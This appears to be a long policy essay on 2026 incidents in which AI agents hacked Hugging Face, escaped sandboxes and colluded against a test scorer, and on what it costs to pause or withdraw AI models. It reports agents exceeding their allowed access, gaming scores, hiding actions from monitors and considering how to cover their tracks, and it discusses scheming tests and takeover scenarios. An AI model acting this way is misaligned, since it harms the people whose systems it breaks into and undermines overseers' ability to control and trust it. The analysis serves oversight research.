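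The agents also cooperated when it did not help them. Several risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the group information. Some had little to lose because they had nearly used up their computing budgets or expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway. But others had large budgets left, and one gave up its remaining chance after other agents pressed it to.

The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although the same model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, so they worry that its summaries may be too charitable. The summaries may also make the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. The counts of motives are therefore less reliable than they look, but the evidence that the break-in happened does not depend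 on them.

### Three readings of the incident

On the harmless reading, the test caused the behavior. ndurner's *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t* calls the episode "reward hacking", earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking task, removed their safeguards and given some of them problems they could not solve. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise its systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products.

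That fall is good evidence that circumstances matter, but it does not make the risk negligible. If half of all agents misbehaved in a test and one in 200 did so in ordinary use, a company running 10,000 agents on similar tasks would still have 50 misbehaving. The hacking test also does not fully explain the behaviour. In May an agent with a spreadsheet task could not open some files it needed, so it tried to break through OpenAI's controls to reach them. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they were not meant to touch, and that the agents probed them more often as training went on.

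A middle reading is that the agents wanted a high score, did not much care how they got it, and had no long-term plan. This would explain why they spent so much effort on the scorer and so little on hiding from people, and why they did not stop when they recognised that something was forbidden.

This account does not easily explain why some agents were willing to give up their own scores. OpenAI thinks these agents may have carried over habits from training where cooperating with other agents was useful. If so, they had learned both to seek high scores and to help one another, even when these goals conflicted.

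Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gives a more alarming reading in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She had expected a few agents acting separately but found a large group pursuing shared projects that outlasted the individual agents. She writes that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks agents will probably be able to keep a group of themselves running secretly inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. Such a group could weaken the company's monitoring and draw in more capable models, until it controlled how the company built new systems.

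Cotra's estimate of the distance to a takeover is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring it. She concedes that the agents were hardly trying to be stealthy, but argues that they could easily have done more to deceive people if people rather than the scorer had been the obstacle. This is plausible, but it concerns what they would have done in a different situation. The investigation did not cover whether they would have done anything worse.

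| Reading | What the agents wanted | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | To finish a badly designed test | The behaviour mostly disappears when tasks are solvable and normal safeguards are on |
| Middle | A high score, whatever the instructions | Cheating takes new forms wherever it pays, but agents do little to avoid discovery afterwards |
| Alarming | Increasingly, more power for the group | Agents try to keep running without permission and hide from people even when no score is at stake |

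The middle reading fits the July evidence best. It explains the fixation on the scorer, which the alarming reading does not, and the knowing disobedience, which the harmless reading plays down. But it is not very reassuring about more capable systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, published before the investigators' report, argues that researchers always expected misaligned AI to pursue an assigned task in ways nobody wanted. A powerful enough system might find that the surest way to get a high score is to control the people who set it. A system that would do so is hostile in the sense that matters here, even if it has no interest in power today.

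Astral Codex Ten also reports that the writer Samuel Hammond distinguishes an AI that misbehaves from a "rogue AI", which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. The July agents reached the internet and other companies' machines, but the published evidence does not show them trying to operate independently of OpenAI. However, the outside investigators did not examine the period after 13 July, when the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued.

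METR wants future investigators to ask whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances and whether particular training runs caused its behaviour, according to The Decoder. The answers would help distinguish the three readings. Researchers could, for example, give copies of the same model a solvable task, an impossible one, and an impossible one in which cheating could not raise the score. If the copies still broke out in the last case, a desire for high scores would not be enough to explain it.

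### Incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. A model that mistakes a real company for part of an exercise has made a factual error. Its actions show dangerous ability, but they are evidence of disobedience only if it realised the target was real and carried on. By contrast, many of OpenAI's agents plainly realised that Hugging Face was off limits.

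An earlier case at Anthropic gives stronger evidence of an intention to deceive. During a test, its model Claude Mythos came across the answers. Astral Codex Ten reports that a tool Anthropic was trying out, which translates a model's internal activity into words, showed Mythos considering how to cover its tracks. In another test, though, Mythos broke out onto the internet and posted details of how it had done so on obscure public websites, which a system with a settled plan to hide its abilities would be unlikely to do.

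The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its hacking tests. One reader of its report describes an agent planning how to answer people who had pointed out that its code was malicious. If that description is accurate, the agent came closer to deceiving people directly than most of OpenAI's did. Wijk and colleagues add that improvised message boards have appeared in incidents with other companies' agents, so this kind of cooperation may not be unique to OpenAI's training.

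### The case that alarms are overstated

Researchers had been reporting signs of scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that a system's developers did not intend, well before these incidents. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe once signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Admirers thought she had invented a name for it, but she might have been naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of his signs followed prompts from his teachers.

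Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming has similar faults. It relies too much on striking anecdotes, describes models in terms suited to people, and often lacks both a clear theory and a proper comparison. Suppose researchers tell a model to achieve its goal at all costs, then let it discover a plan to replace it. If it sabotages the plan, it may be protecting itself, following the instruction or continuing a familiar kind of story. The researchers can tell these explanations apart only by changing one element at a time and seeing whether the sabotage stops.

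This criticism is about the quality of the evidence and leaves open whether future systems will scheme. Researchers can fairly reply that one well-documented case shows that a behaviour is possible, which matters if the behaviour could be catastrophic. But one case cannot show how common the behaviour is or what causes it, and a decision to withdraw a system depends on both.

Some of the criticism doesn't apply to the break-in at Hugging Face, because nobody staged it, the agents' instructions ruled out the methods they used, and hundreds of agents behaved in much the same way. But Summerfield would still worry that the investigation describes agents as "altruistic" and "excited", and that many of its examples are short extracts that an AI selected. The best comparisons come from OpenAI, which found that agents were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and when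 they could reason for longer. Those results support the explanation that persistence and impossible tasks led to the cheating, but they do not show that the agents wanted power.

### The case that reassurance is overstated

Good behaviour can also mislead. A hostile model that can detect when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, could behave well until the test is over.

Suppose 10% of models are hostile, and a test exposes 80% of the hostile models that don't recognise it. Harmless models always pass. If no hostile model recognises the test, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being hostile. But if hostile models recognise the test 90% of the time and behave well whenever they do, the test exposes only 8% of them, and a model that passes has about a 9% chance of being hostile.

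OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research found a milder form of this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. It acted covertly less often when the researchers altered its reasoning to make it more aware of being tested, and more often when they made it less aware. They concluded that awareness of being tested might account for part of the improvement.

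The July agents are an exception, because they knew they were in a test and misbehaved anyway. They focused on the automated scorer and apparently gave little thought to the people who might later read their transcripts. A model that took those readers into account might have been much harder to catch.

Investigators learned about the agents' goals mainly from their written reasoning. Some of it was too compressed for Wijk and colleagues to understand, and many messages made little sense without their context. Written reasoning is also useful only while models have no incentive to disguise it. OpenAI says it tries to avoid training models on the content of their reasoning, because punishing a model for writing down a bad plan could teach it to leave the plan out of its reasoning. The Mythos case suggests that investigators could instead examine a model's internal activity directly, but the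 tools for doing so are still imperfect.

Because a system may detect that it is being tested, people already convinced that it is hostile may also be tempted to treat every good result as more deception, as analysts did when inspectors found no weapons in Iraq. A test is useful only if its designers say beforehand which results would make them more worried and which would make them less worried.

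### Telling a model that it will be deleted

In a test for hidden aims, a hostile system should lose by behaving well. In *Testing for Scheming with Model Deletion*, the blogger guive develops such a test from an idea by Matthew Barnett. Developers train a model in a secure data centre and tell it that they will soon delete its weights, which they must really intend to do. A model with long-term aims of its own will never achieve them if it waits quietly, so it has a reason to escape or to bargain by admitting what it wants. A model without such aims has much less reason to resist.

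The test would be most informative if the model resisted. The author starts with a 10% chance that the next much larger language model will be a schemer. He guesses that a schemer would try to escape 55% of the time and another model 5% of the time, so an escape attempt would raise the chance of scheming to 55%. If the model accepted deletion, the chance that it was not a schemer would rise only from 90% to about 96%. These are one person's guesses, but it is reasonable to treat resistance as stronger evidence than acceptance, because a schemer might have several reasons to stay quiet.

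The simplest problem with testing whether a model accepts deletion is that it might not believe the threat. One proposal is that developers could sign a contract to pay someone $10 billion if they failed to delete a model that accepted deletion, and show the model the contract. The model might still suspect a forgery. Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of its released models would make the problem worse by giving its models good reason to doubt the threat. If Anthropic made an exception for the test, its other models would have less reason to trust the promise.

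A schemer might also sacrifice itself so that developers would keep building models with similar aims. guive thinks this is less likely if the model cares about its own future, is impatient, or cannot predict what later models will want. But some of the July agents gave up their own chances to help other agents, which makes the objection more serious. A related objection is that a schemer might accept deletion because it expected future AIs to reward it somehow. But future people might equally want to reward a model that had confessed, so hope of a reward could push the model either way.

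The last objection is that a model that tries to escape may only be imitating the many stories it has read about machines that refuse to be switched off. Researchers could trace which training texts most influenced the attempt, and treat it as weaker evidence of hostility if it drew heavily on science fiction. They could also tell identical copies of the model that their weights would be stored rather than deleted. If the copies resisted storage as often as deletion, imitation or a general dislike of interruption would explain the attempt better than a plan that depended on survival.

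Deleting an advanced model also raises substantial practical objections. It would waste the money spent on training, though companies could share that cost or test a slightly altered copy. The model might also escape, but the author thinks this adds little risk because a scheming model would find easier opportunities once it was in public use. That reply is weaker if the developers would otherwise keep the model confined. He also takes seriously the possibility that deletion would wrong the model, if it can be wronged.

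The test is meant to detect long-term aims, so it could easily miss the kind of misbehaviour seen in July. An agent whose only aim was a high score on its current task might break into another company to finish the task, yet accept deletion afterwards.

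## What it costs to curb an AI that people use

If tests make a widely used AI look dangerous, the harm from curbing it could range from a few weeks of lost sales to the failure of networks that hospitals and banks rely on.

### From a delayed release to a shutdown

The table lists six measures, roughly from the mildest to the most severe.

| Measure | Who pays | How soon | Whether it can be undone |
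|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying a release | The developer, and people the new model would have helped | From the planned release date | Yes, by releasing the model later |
| Pausing a training run | The developer and its investors | Mostly months later, when the next model is late | Yes, though rivals may have caught up |
| Restricting some functions | Users who need those functions for legitimate work | At once | Yes, usually quickly |
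| Withdrawing a model in use | Its customers and the developer | At once | Mostly, though some customers may not return |
| Stopping all training above a limit | Leading developers, chip makers and everyone who would gain from better AI | Over several years | Slowly, if factories and chips have to change |
| Shutting down data centres or networks | Everyone who relies on them | At once | Only in part, since deaths and destroyed equipment are permanent |

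Companies can keep selling existing products while they delay new ones. Anthropic kept selling Claude when it postponed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks in November 2026, a delay described in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Developers worry more about rivals catching up than about losing current sales. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. If every American company held back new models for six months, Chinese developers would have nothing newer to copy, so the gap might hardly change. However, there is little evidence on how much they gain by copying. The argument also doesn't help a company that delays alone, because its customers can switch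 to an American rival the same day.

A developer can also release a model to only a few customers. In 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to its model Mythos, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. One apparent reason was a fear that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both more customers and the government. When computing power is scarce, a limited release costs the developer less, because the developer can use the spare chips to sell access to another model.

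Blocking hacking requests would make little difference to most users, but security staff need the same abilities for defence. Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, has explained how his company used AI to fight an attack, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*.

A more severe measure is not always more effective. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that once developers have trained a dangerous system, limits on running it matter more than limits on training. A company that found signs of hostility in a model already on sale would therefore achieve little by pausing work on the next one. Withdrawing the model also fails if the developer has published its weights, because anyone may have kept a copy. The forum post *We need a hardware moratorium now* adds that people with the weights can cheaply remove a model's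 safety training.

### How much is at stake

Anthropic has published detailed accounts because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It reported revenue of $16.96 billion for July to September, up from $11.56 billion in the previous quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. That is about $184 million a day. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year.

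Losing all its revenue for six weeks would cost Anthropic about $7.7 billion. It could survive that, since it held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*. A long halt to new models would be more dangerous. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That is around 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* argues that Anthropic must increase its annual revenue to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup that spending. If this growth depends on better models, a long halt would put it at risk.

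Figures for use are less certain. OpenAI claimed more than 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT in February 2026, but outsiders have not confirmed the number. At the end of 2025 the US Census Bureau estimated that about 18% of American firms used AI, while the consulting firm McKinsey found that 88% of the organisations in its survey used it for at least one task. The Census Bureau's sample includes many very small firms, and McKinsey's is skewed towards large ones. Neither percentage shows how much a firm would lose without AI, since a firm that uses it once a fortnight counts the same as one that depends on it.

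All these numbers overstate what people would lose if one developer withdrew a model, because most users could switch to another company's model or an older one. Anthropic warns in a filing that customers might move to cheaper or open-source alternatives. Suppose customers value a model at 100 and the next best at 90. If the first is withdrawn, they lose only 10, although its developer may lose every sale. If governments withdrew all comparable models at once, customers would lose most of the 100, but no developer would lose customers to a rival.

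A company's revenue is the most it could lose in current sales if its AI were curbed. Revenue can understate the benefit to users, since most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, and it leaves out the sales the company expected to gain by growing.

Even so, lost sales give a rough idea of how strong the evidence needs to be. Suppose a hostile AI would kill 100,000 people, a harm of $1 trillion at the $10 million per life that American policymakers use. If withdrawing all of Anthropic's products for three months cost $17 billion and averted half the harm, the strike threshold would be 3.4%. If users could replace 90% of the lost value, it would be 0.34%. But if Anthropic bore only 2% of the harm and all of the lost sales, its own threshold would be 170%, so it would lose money by withdrawing the products even if it were certain of the danger.

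### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, because it saw no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train the company's models. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later. Because the order was sudden and applied only to Italy, economists could compare programmers there with similar ones elsewhere.

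*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) tracks the hourly output of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and publish code. It compares the change in Italy after the country blocked ChatGPT with the change in other European countries over the same days, to rule out causes that affected all of them equally. Before the block, Italian programmers published finished software at much the same rate as the others. Their output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block, then recovered. Activities on GitHub that ChatGPT doesn't help with did not change, so an unrelated event in Italy is a less likely cause. Searches for ways around the block rose sharply, so part of the recovery probably came from people evading it.

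A later study, *Beyond Code* (2025), found a smaller loss over a longer period. It compares Italian developers with similar ones abroad and estimates that the Italians' productivity was 6.4% lower during the block and returned to its earlier level afterwards. The two results may be compatible, since halving output on two of about 20 working days would lower the month's total by 5%, but the studies do not measure output in exactly the same way.

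The losses were also uneven. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users, experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code, possibly because they were no longer wasting time on poor answers from ChatGPT. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that the block did not cover.

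These results suggest that a short, local withdrawal causes modest and temporary losses when people have substitutes. They provide little evidence about the effects of a withdrawal now. In 2023 programmers mostly asked ChatGPT questions and copied the answers, whereas Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. A company that works this way could not return to its old methods in two days, especially if it had since hired fewer programmers.

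### GPT-4o and Fable 5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without warning. Many users complained that they had lost a tool their work depended on, and some said they had lost a companion. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and the company did so within the week.

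GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4o on most tests, so anyone judging by usefulness alone would have expected users to lose almost nothing. These users missed GPT-4o's manner, which the new model did not reproduce. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, and bringing it back was an easy decision. A company that withdrew a model for fear that it might be hostile would face the same complaints, but they would not be evidence that the company was wrong.

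OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with two weeks' notice. It said only about 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. With 900 million users, that could still be several hundred thousand people. Some of them protested again, but OpenAI did not reverse the decision. A developer can make a withdrawal easier by moving users to a substitute first, but that takes months, which it may not have if the danger is urgent.

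A more abrupt withdrawal came on 12 June 2026, when the American government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Its other models stayed available.

Nobody appears to have measured how much work customers lost. The available figures mostly concern investors. Exame's *Crise com governo dos EUA já mexeu no valuation pré-IPO da Anthropic* (2026) reports that a contract tracking the expected price of Anthropic's shares fell 3.7% over the weekend. It also quotes prices of about $1,800 before the order and $1,627 the next day, a drop of nearly 10%, so the contract may have partly recovered by Sunday. Traders held only about $8.6 million of these contracts, so the price is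 a weak guide to Anthropic's value. The forecasting company FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would list its shares by May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, in what UA.News calls the largest initial public offering in history.

Customers faced some smaller problems. Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had bought or upgraded a subscription around Fable 5's release, but some Americans struggled to get them, according to VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*. Europeans had less trouble because EU law lets them cancel a digital service within 14 days. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies that had built the model into their own tools might have to control which employees could use it, even indirectly. The analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that he expected such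 orders to make other developers wary of releasing models and to push foreign customers towards suppliers in their own countries.

The damage stayed small mainly because most of Anthropic's business did not depend on the suspended models. Exame notes that Claude Code, its programming tool and main source of revenue, ran on other models. Fable 5 was also only three days old, so few customers could have come to rely on it. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the next quarter, down from 146% in the quarter before. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to stronger competition and to users' dislike of some of Anthropic's models. The suspension therefore shows that withdrawing a new model can be cheap, but not what it would cost to withdraw one that customers had built their work around for a year.

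### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a way to keep existing models in use while stopping the development of stronger ones. Under their "hardwired pause", factories would stop making chips that can train new models at the frontier of capability and instead make chips that can only run models regulators have approved. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, who helped write the proposal, argue in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that such a pause could last a decade or more.

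Running a model, or inference, means passing a question through fixed weights to get an answer. Training also requires calculating and applying a change to each weight, billions of times over, on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A chip that lacks some of the operations needed for training can still run a model quickly. In the strictest version of such a chip, the manufacturer builds one model's weights into the circuits so that nobody can alter them.

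Such chips already exist. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) cites the HC1, a chip from the company Taalas with Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model built into it. Taalas says the chip produces up to 17,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. Few companies want hardwired chips at present because the model is out of date before the chip is ready. Llama 3.1 was already about a year and a half old when the HC1 appeared in February 2026. This problem would largely disappear if nobody could train new frontier models.

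Most of the world's AI hardware can both train and run models. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several leading chips that do both, including Amazon's Trainium2, about 500,000 of which train and run Anthropic's models. Until inference-only chips replaced this hardware, governments would have to register it and check that nobody was using it for training.

The researchers think governments could manage this because making advanced chips depends on so few companies. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from a single German firm. Cheating would also require a huge amount of hardware. Fithian told Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train Astra, and that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. But he admits that the tools for verifying how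 chips are used still need work, and the full ten-year plan requires both the United States and China to take part.

The proposal would preserve much of AI's current benefit. It would also reduce the risk of a sudden jump in capabilities when the pause ended, because no new stock of training chips would build up. The main loss would be the benefits of better models. On Jones's figures, that loss could be very large if those models would have lengthened lives, although the proposal would allow supervised training for declared scientific work. Chip makers would have to redesign their products, and developers that had borrowed or spent heavily in the hope of selling better models might fail. The surviving developers would face little competition, so the version of the article in Mint recommends regulation to stop them from exploiting their position.

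The pause would address the fear that a future model will be much more capable and hostile. It would do much less about a hostile model that regulators had already approved, because the new chips would let people run more copies of it, faster. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed no further training for the attack. People could also make an existing model more capable by giving it better tools or more time to reason. If a model's weights were part of the chip, its developer could not retrain it to remove a flaw and would have to rely on outside controls or replace the hardware. A hardwired pause would therefore make thorough testing before approval more important, but those tests are least reliable when a model can recognise them.

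Other proposals aim to limit AI's danger while keeping its benefits, without new chips. *How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, includes the option of making companies use all their computing power for inference for a time. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends waiting until AI systems that do AI research cross a danger threshold, then giving companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. Because neither measure requires replacing the world's chips, governments could introduce and lift either one much faster, but a company or government could also break the rules more easily.

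### Whether a training ban needs mass surveillance

At a conference in New York in November 2026, Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Under his proposal, companies could still sell access to their models and train narrow ones, such as ones that predict protein shapes. Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", Constantin reports.

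The objection is much stronger against a ban on all training than against a limit on the largest runs. Eichengreen and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to catch someone training a small model on a single computer. A government that tried would have to watch what people did on ordinary machines. But a run with 100,000 chips needs a huge building and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could monitor a few dozen companies and leave everyone else alone, much as they monitor nuclear plants without searching homes.

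But the two kinds of ban could become more alike over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. Suppose the number of chips needed to train a model like Astra halves every year. A run that took 100,000 chips at the start of the pause would take about 3,100 after five years and about 100 after ten. Inspectors would then have to watch thousands of smaller sites to prevent the same training run. A pause would also slow research on efficiency, since much of it requires large experiments, but probably would not end it.

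Hodak's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that governments could enforce a fixed limit indefinitely with light monitoring, but it is weaker against a pause of a few years. Even a pause that short would give the institutions running it detailed knowledge of what companies did with their computers, and governments might misuse that knowledge or refuse to give it up. Avoiding such institutions is one of the conditions Fist and colleagues set for any new AI policy.

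### Stopping an AI that has already spread

While a model runs only in its developer's data centres, the developer can switch it off, with consequences similar to those of any other withdrawal. If a hostile AI copied itself to computers around the world, stopping it might require damaging systems that everyone uses. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines three extreme responses: detonating a nuclear weapon high above the Earth to create an electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, and using specialised AI systems against the rogue one.

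Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports that RAND found none of the options for stopping a rogue AI reliable, and that all of them risked severe harm to bystanders. An electromagnetic pulse could destroy the electronics that power and water supplies depend on, and people would die as hospitals and food deliveries failed. Shutting down the internet would halt payments and emergency communications. It might also be impossible because the network has so many cables and alternative routes, according to 112.ua's account of Vermeer's work. Using a specialised AI against the rogue system would do less damage at first, but the rogue system might take control of it.

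Suppose a rogue AI would do 1,000 units of harm, and shutting down the internet would do 300 units and avert a fifth of the AI's harm. The strike threshold is 300/(0.2 × 1,000), or 150%, so a government could not justify the shutdown even if it were certain of the threat. If the shutdown averted three-fifths of the harm, the threshold would be 50%, but a government could not test how well a shutdown works in advance without causing much of the damage a shutdown would do.

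Officials would also need to know who or what was behind an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as one of their most important needs. Officials who mistakenly blamed another country might attack it while the AI continued to spread. They might also blame an AI for a human attack and shut down systems that millions of people needed, without stopping the attackers.

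## Whether developers and governments would act before hostility is clear

Once a hostile AI has spread across the internet, officials have only bad options. It would be much easier to curb while it still runs in its developer's data centres, but people may then disagree about what it wants. Some researchers expect developers and governments not to act at that stage. How developers and governments behaved in 2025 and 2026 gives a first indication of whether that prediction is right.

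### The argument that nobody will act in time

The pessimistic argument has four premises:

1. A dangerous AI will earn money and have many users before anyone can show that it is hostile.
2. Those able to curb it would pay for doing so at once, while the harm they averted would fall mostly on other people and might never have happened.
3. Each developer and government expects its competitors to carry on.
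4. Any evidence short of open hostility has a possible innocent explanation.

The conclusion is that everyone with the power to curb the AI will wait until its hostility is obvious, which may be too late.

On the podcast Consistently Candid (*#14 Buck Shlegeris on AI control*), Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, doubts that catching an AI trying to escape would be enough to make its developer withdraw it. Few warnings could be clearer, but the developer's staff might blame a faulty test or think the model was imitating science fiction. Anyone who wanted to keep using the model would need only one explanation that their managers accepted.

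Levy and the nuclear strategist Bernard Brodie, writing about war, both observed that leaders are similarly reluctant to accept a sure loss now for a speculative gain.

The premises give reasons to wait, but these do not always outweigh the reasons to act. The developer in the earlier example, which would bear 20 units of the harm its AI might do, would not withdraw the AI unless it was certain of the danger. But if it would lose only 1 unit by pausing, and the pause would avert half the harm, it would pause once it put the probability of danger above 1/(0.5 × 20), or 10%. Even a selfish developer would then act on fairly weak evidence. The argument therefore predicts inaction mainly where curbing an AI means giving up a lot, and a fair test of it has to consider how much was given up in each case of restraint.

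### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

Two cases from 2025 show developers acting before they were sure of a danger, though neither danger was a hostile AI. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against helping people make biological and other weapons. The company had not established that the model needed them, but it could not rule this out, and its policy called for caution in such cases.

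A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. It began removing the update three days after its release. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off before the release, but the company went ahead because the users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly and easily, but it had first let popularity outweigh an ambiguous warning, much as the pessimistic argument predicts.

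The larger acts of restraint came in 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face and the break-ins by Anthropic's models.

| Measure | Trigger | Length | What the company gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training, August | The attack on Hugging Face and concern about Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks for training aimed at products; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | Progress on new models |
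| Anthropic halts outside hacking tests and riskier training environments, August | Its models' break-ins at three organisations | Several weeks | Some test results and training |
| OpenAI pauses training again, September | A research model's escape onto the internet | 11 days | Training and internal use of its most capable models |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authority | It dropped a release planned for October | Sales of a new model |

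OpenAI says it ended its September training pause on 1 October, after repairing security weaknesses found by its own AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained it, blocked internet access and set teams of agents to look for other ways out. According to the company's account, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to separate them.

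The pause also had a public benefit. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool used in much web software, and attackers could have exploited it to run their own code on other people's machines. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in February without realising it was a security problem, but they did not release a new version until OpenAI told them about the flaw.

But OpenAI alone decided when its systems were safe enough. It announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after training had resumed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several further weaknesses they had found in a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards on its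 working systems, but they had not verified the repairs.

According to The Tribune, OpenAI said only that its tests had revealed no easy way for agents to get online while hiding what they were doing. A more capable model might be able to use a difficult one. The tests were therefore good evidence that OpenAI had closed the known gaps, but weaker evidence that it could contain its next model.

### Three readings of the pauses

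An optimist can point out that these companies stopped valuable work without a court order and while their competitors carried on. Before 2026, many people doubted that a leading developer would do this. The optimist's best evidence is that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra based on internal tests, before any customer had used it. In November, Anthropic also decided to postpone training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, which is longer than either of OpenAI's pauses.

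A pessimist can reply that the pauses were short and mostly followed harm. If a large training run takes five months, stopping for 11 days lengthens it by about 7%. The same delay is about 6% of the six or seven months by which ChinaTalk estimates that American developers lead Chinese ones. None of the four measures in the table took a model away from people who already used it. A pessimist would expect such measures from a developer with a low threshold for measures that set it back only slightly.

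A third reading is that the companies were protecting their business. An agent that breaks into other companies may lead to lawsuits, and a model that ignores the limits of its task is a poor product. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had reason to look responsible. A pause made for profit can still prevent harm, but the motive matters for predicting what a company will do when safety and profit conflict. They would conflict over a model that pleased its customers, obeyed instructions in public use and showed signs of hidden aims only in a few difficult tests.

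The pauses don't show which reading is right, because developers with very different priorities might have done the same. Suppose half of all developers are cautious, meaning they would withdraw a profitable model on strong but inconclusive evidence that it was hostile. If 95% of the cautious developers and 80% of the others would pause training for 11 days after an embarrassing escape, seeing such a pause should raise an observer's confidence that a developer is cautious only from 50% to about 54%. Withdrawing a best-selling model after a worrying test would be stronger evidence, though nobody has yet seen a developer do this. If 40% of the cautious developers but only 5% of the others would do it, seeing it should raise the observer's confidence from 50% to about 89%.

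### Whether warnings come before customers

In most of the 2026 incidents, people noticed the danger before the AI was in wide use. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, and a research model was also responsible for the September escape. OpenAI could therefore respond without withdrawing anything the public was using. If future models reveal dangerous tendencies during training, developers will learn of them when it is easiest to act.

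This might not last, for two reasons. First, a model that recognises tests could behave well until its release. Second, the distinction between a research model and a working one weakens when developers use unreleased models to write code and run experiments. Such a model has no paying customers, but the company's staff already depend on it, so stopping it would delay their other work.

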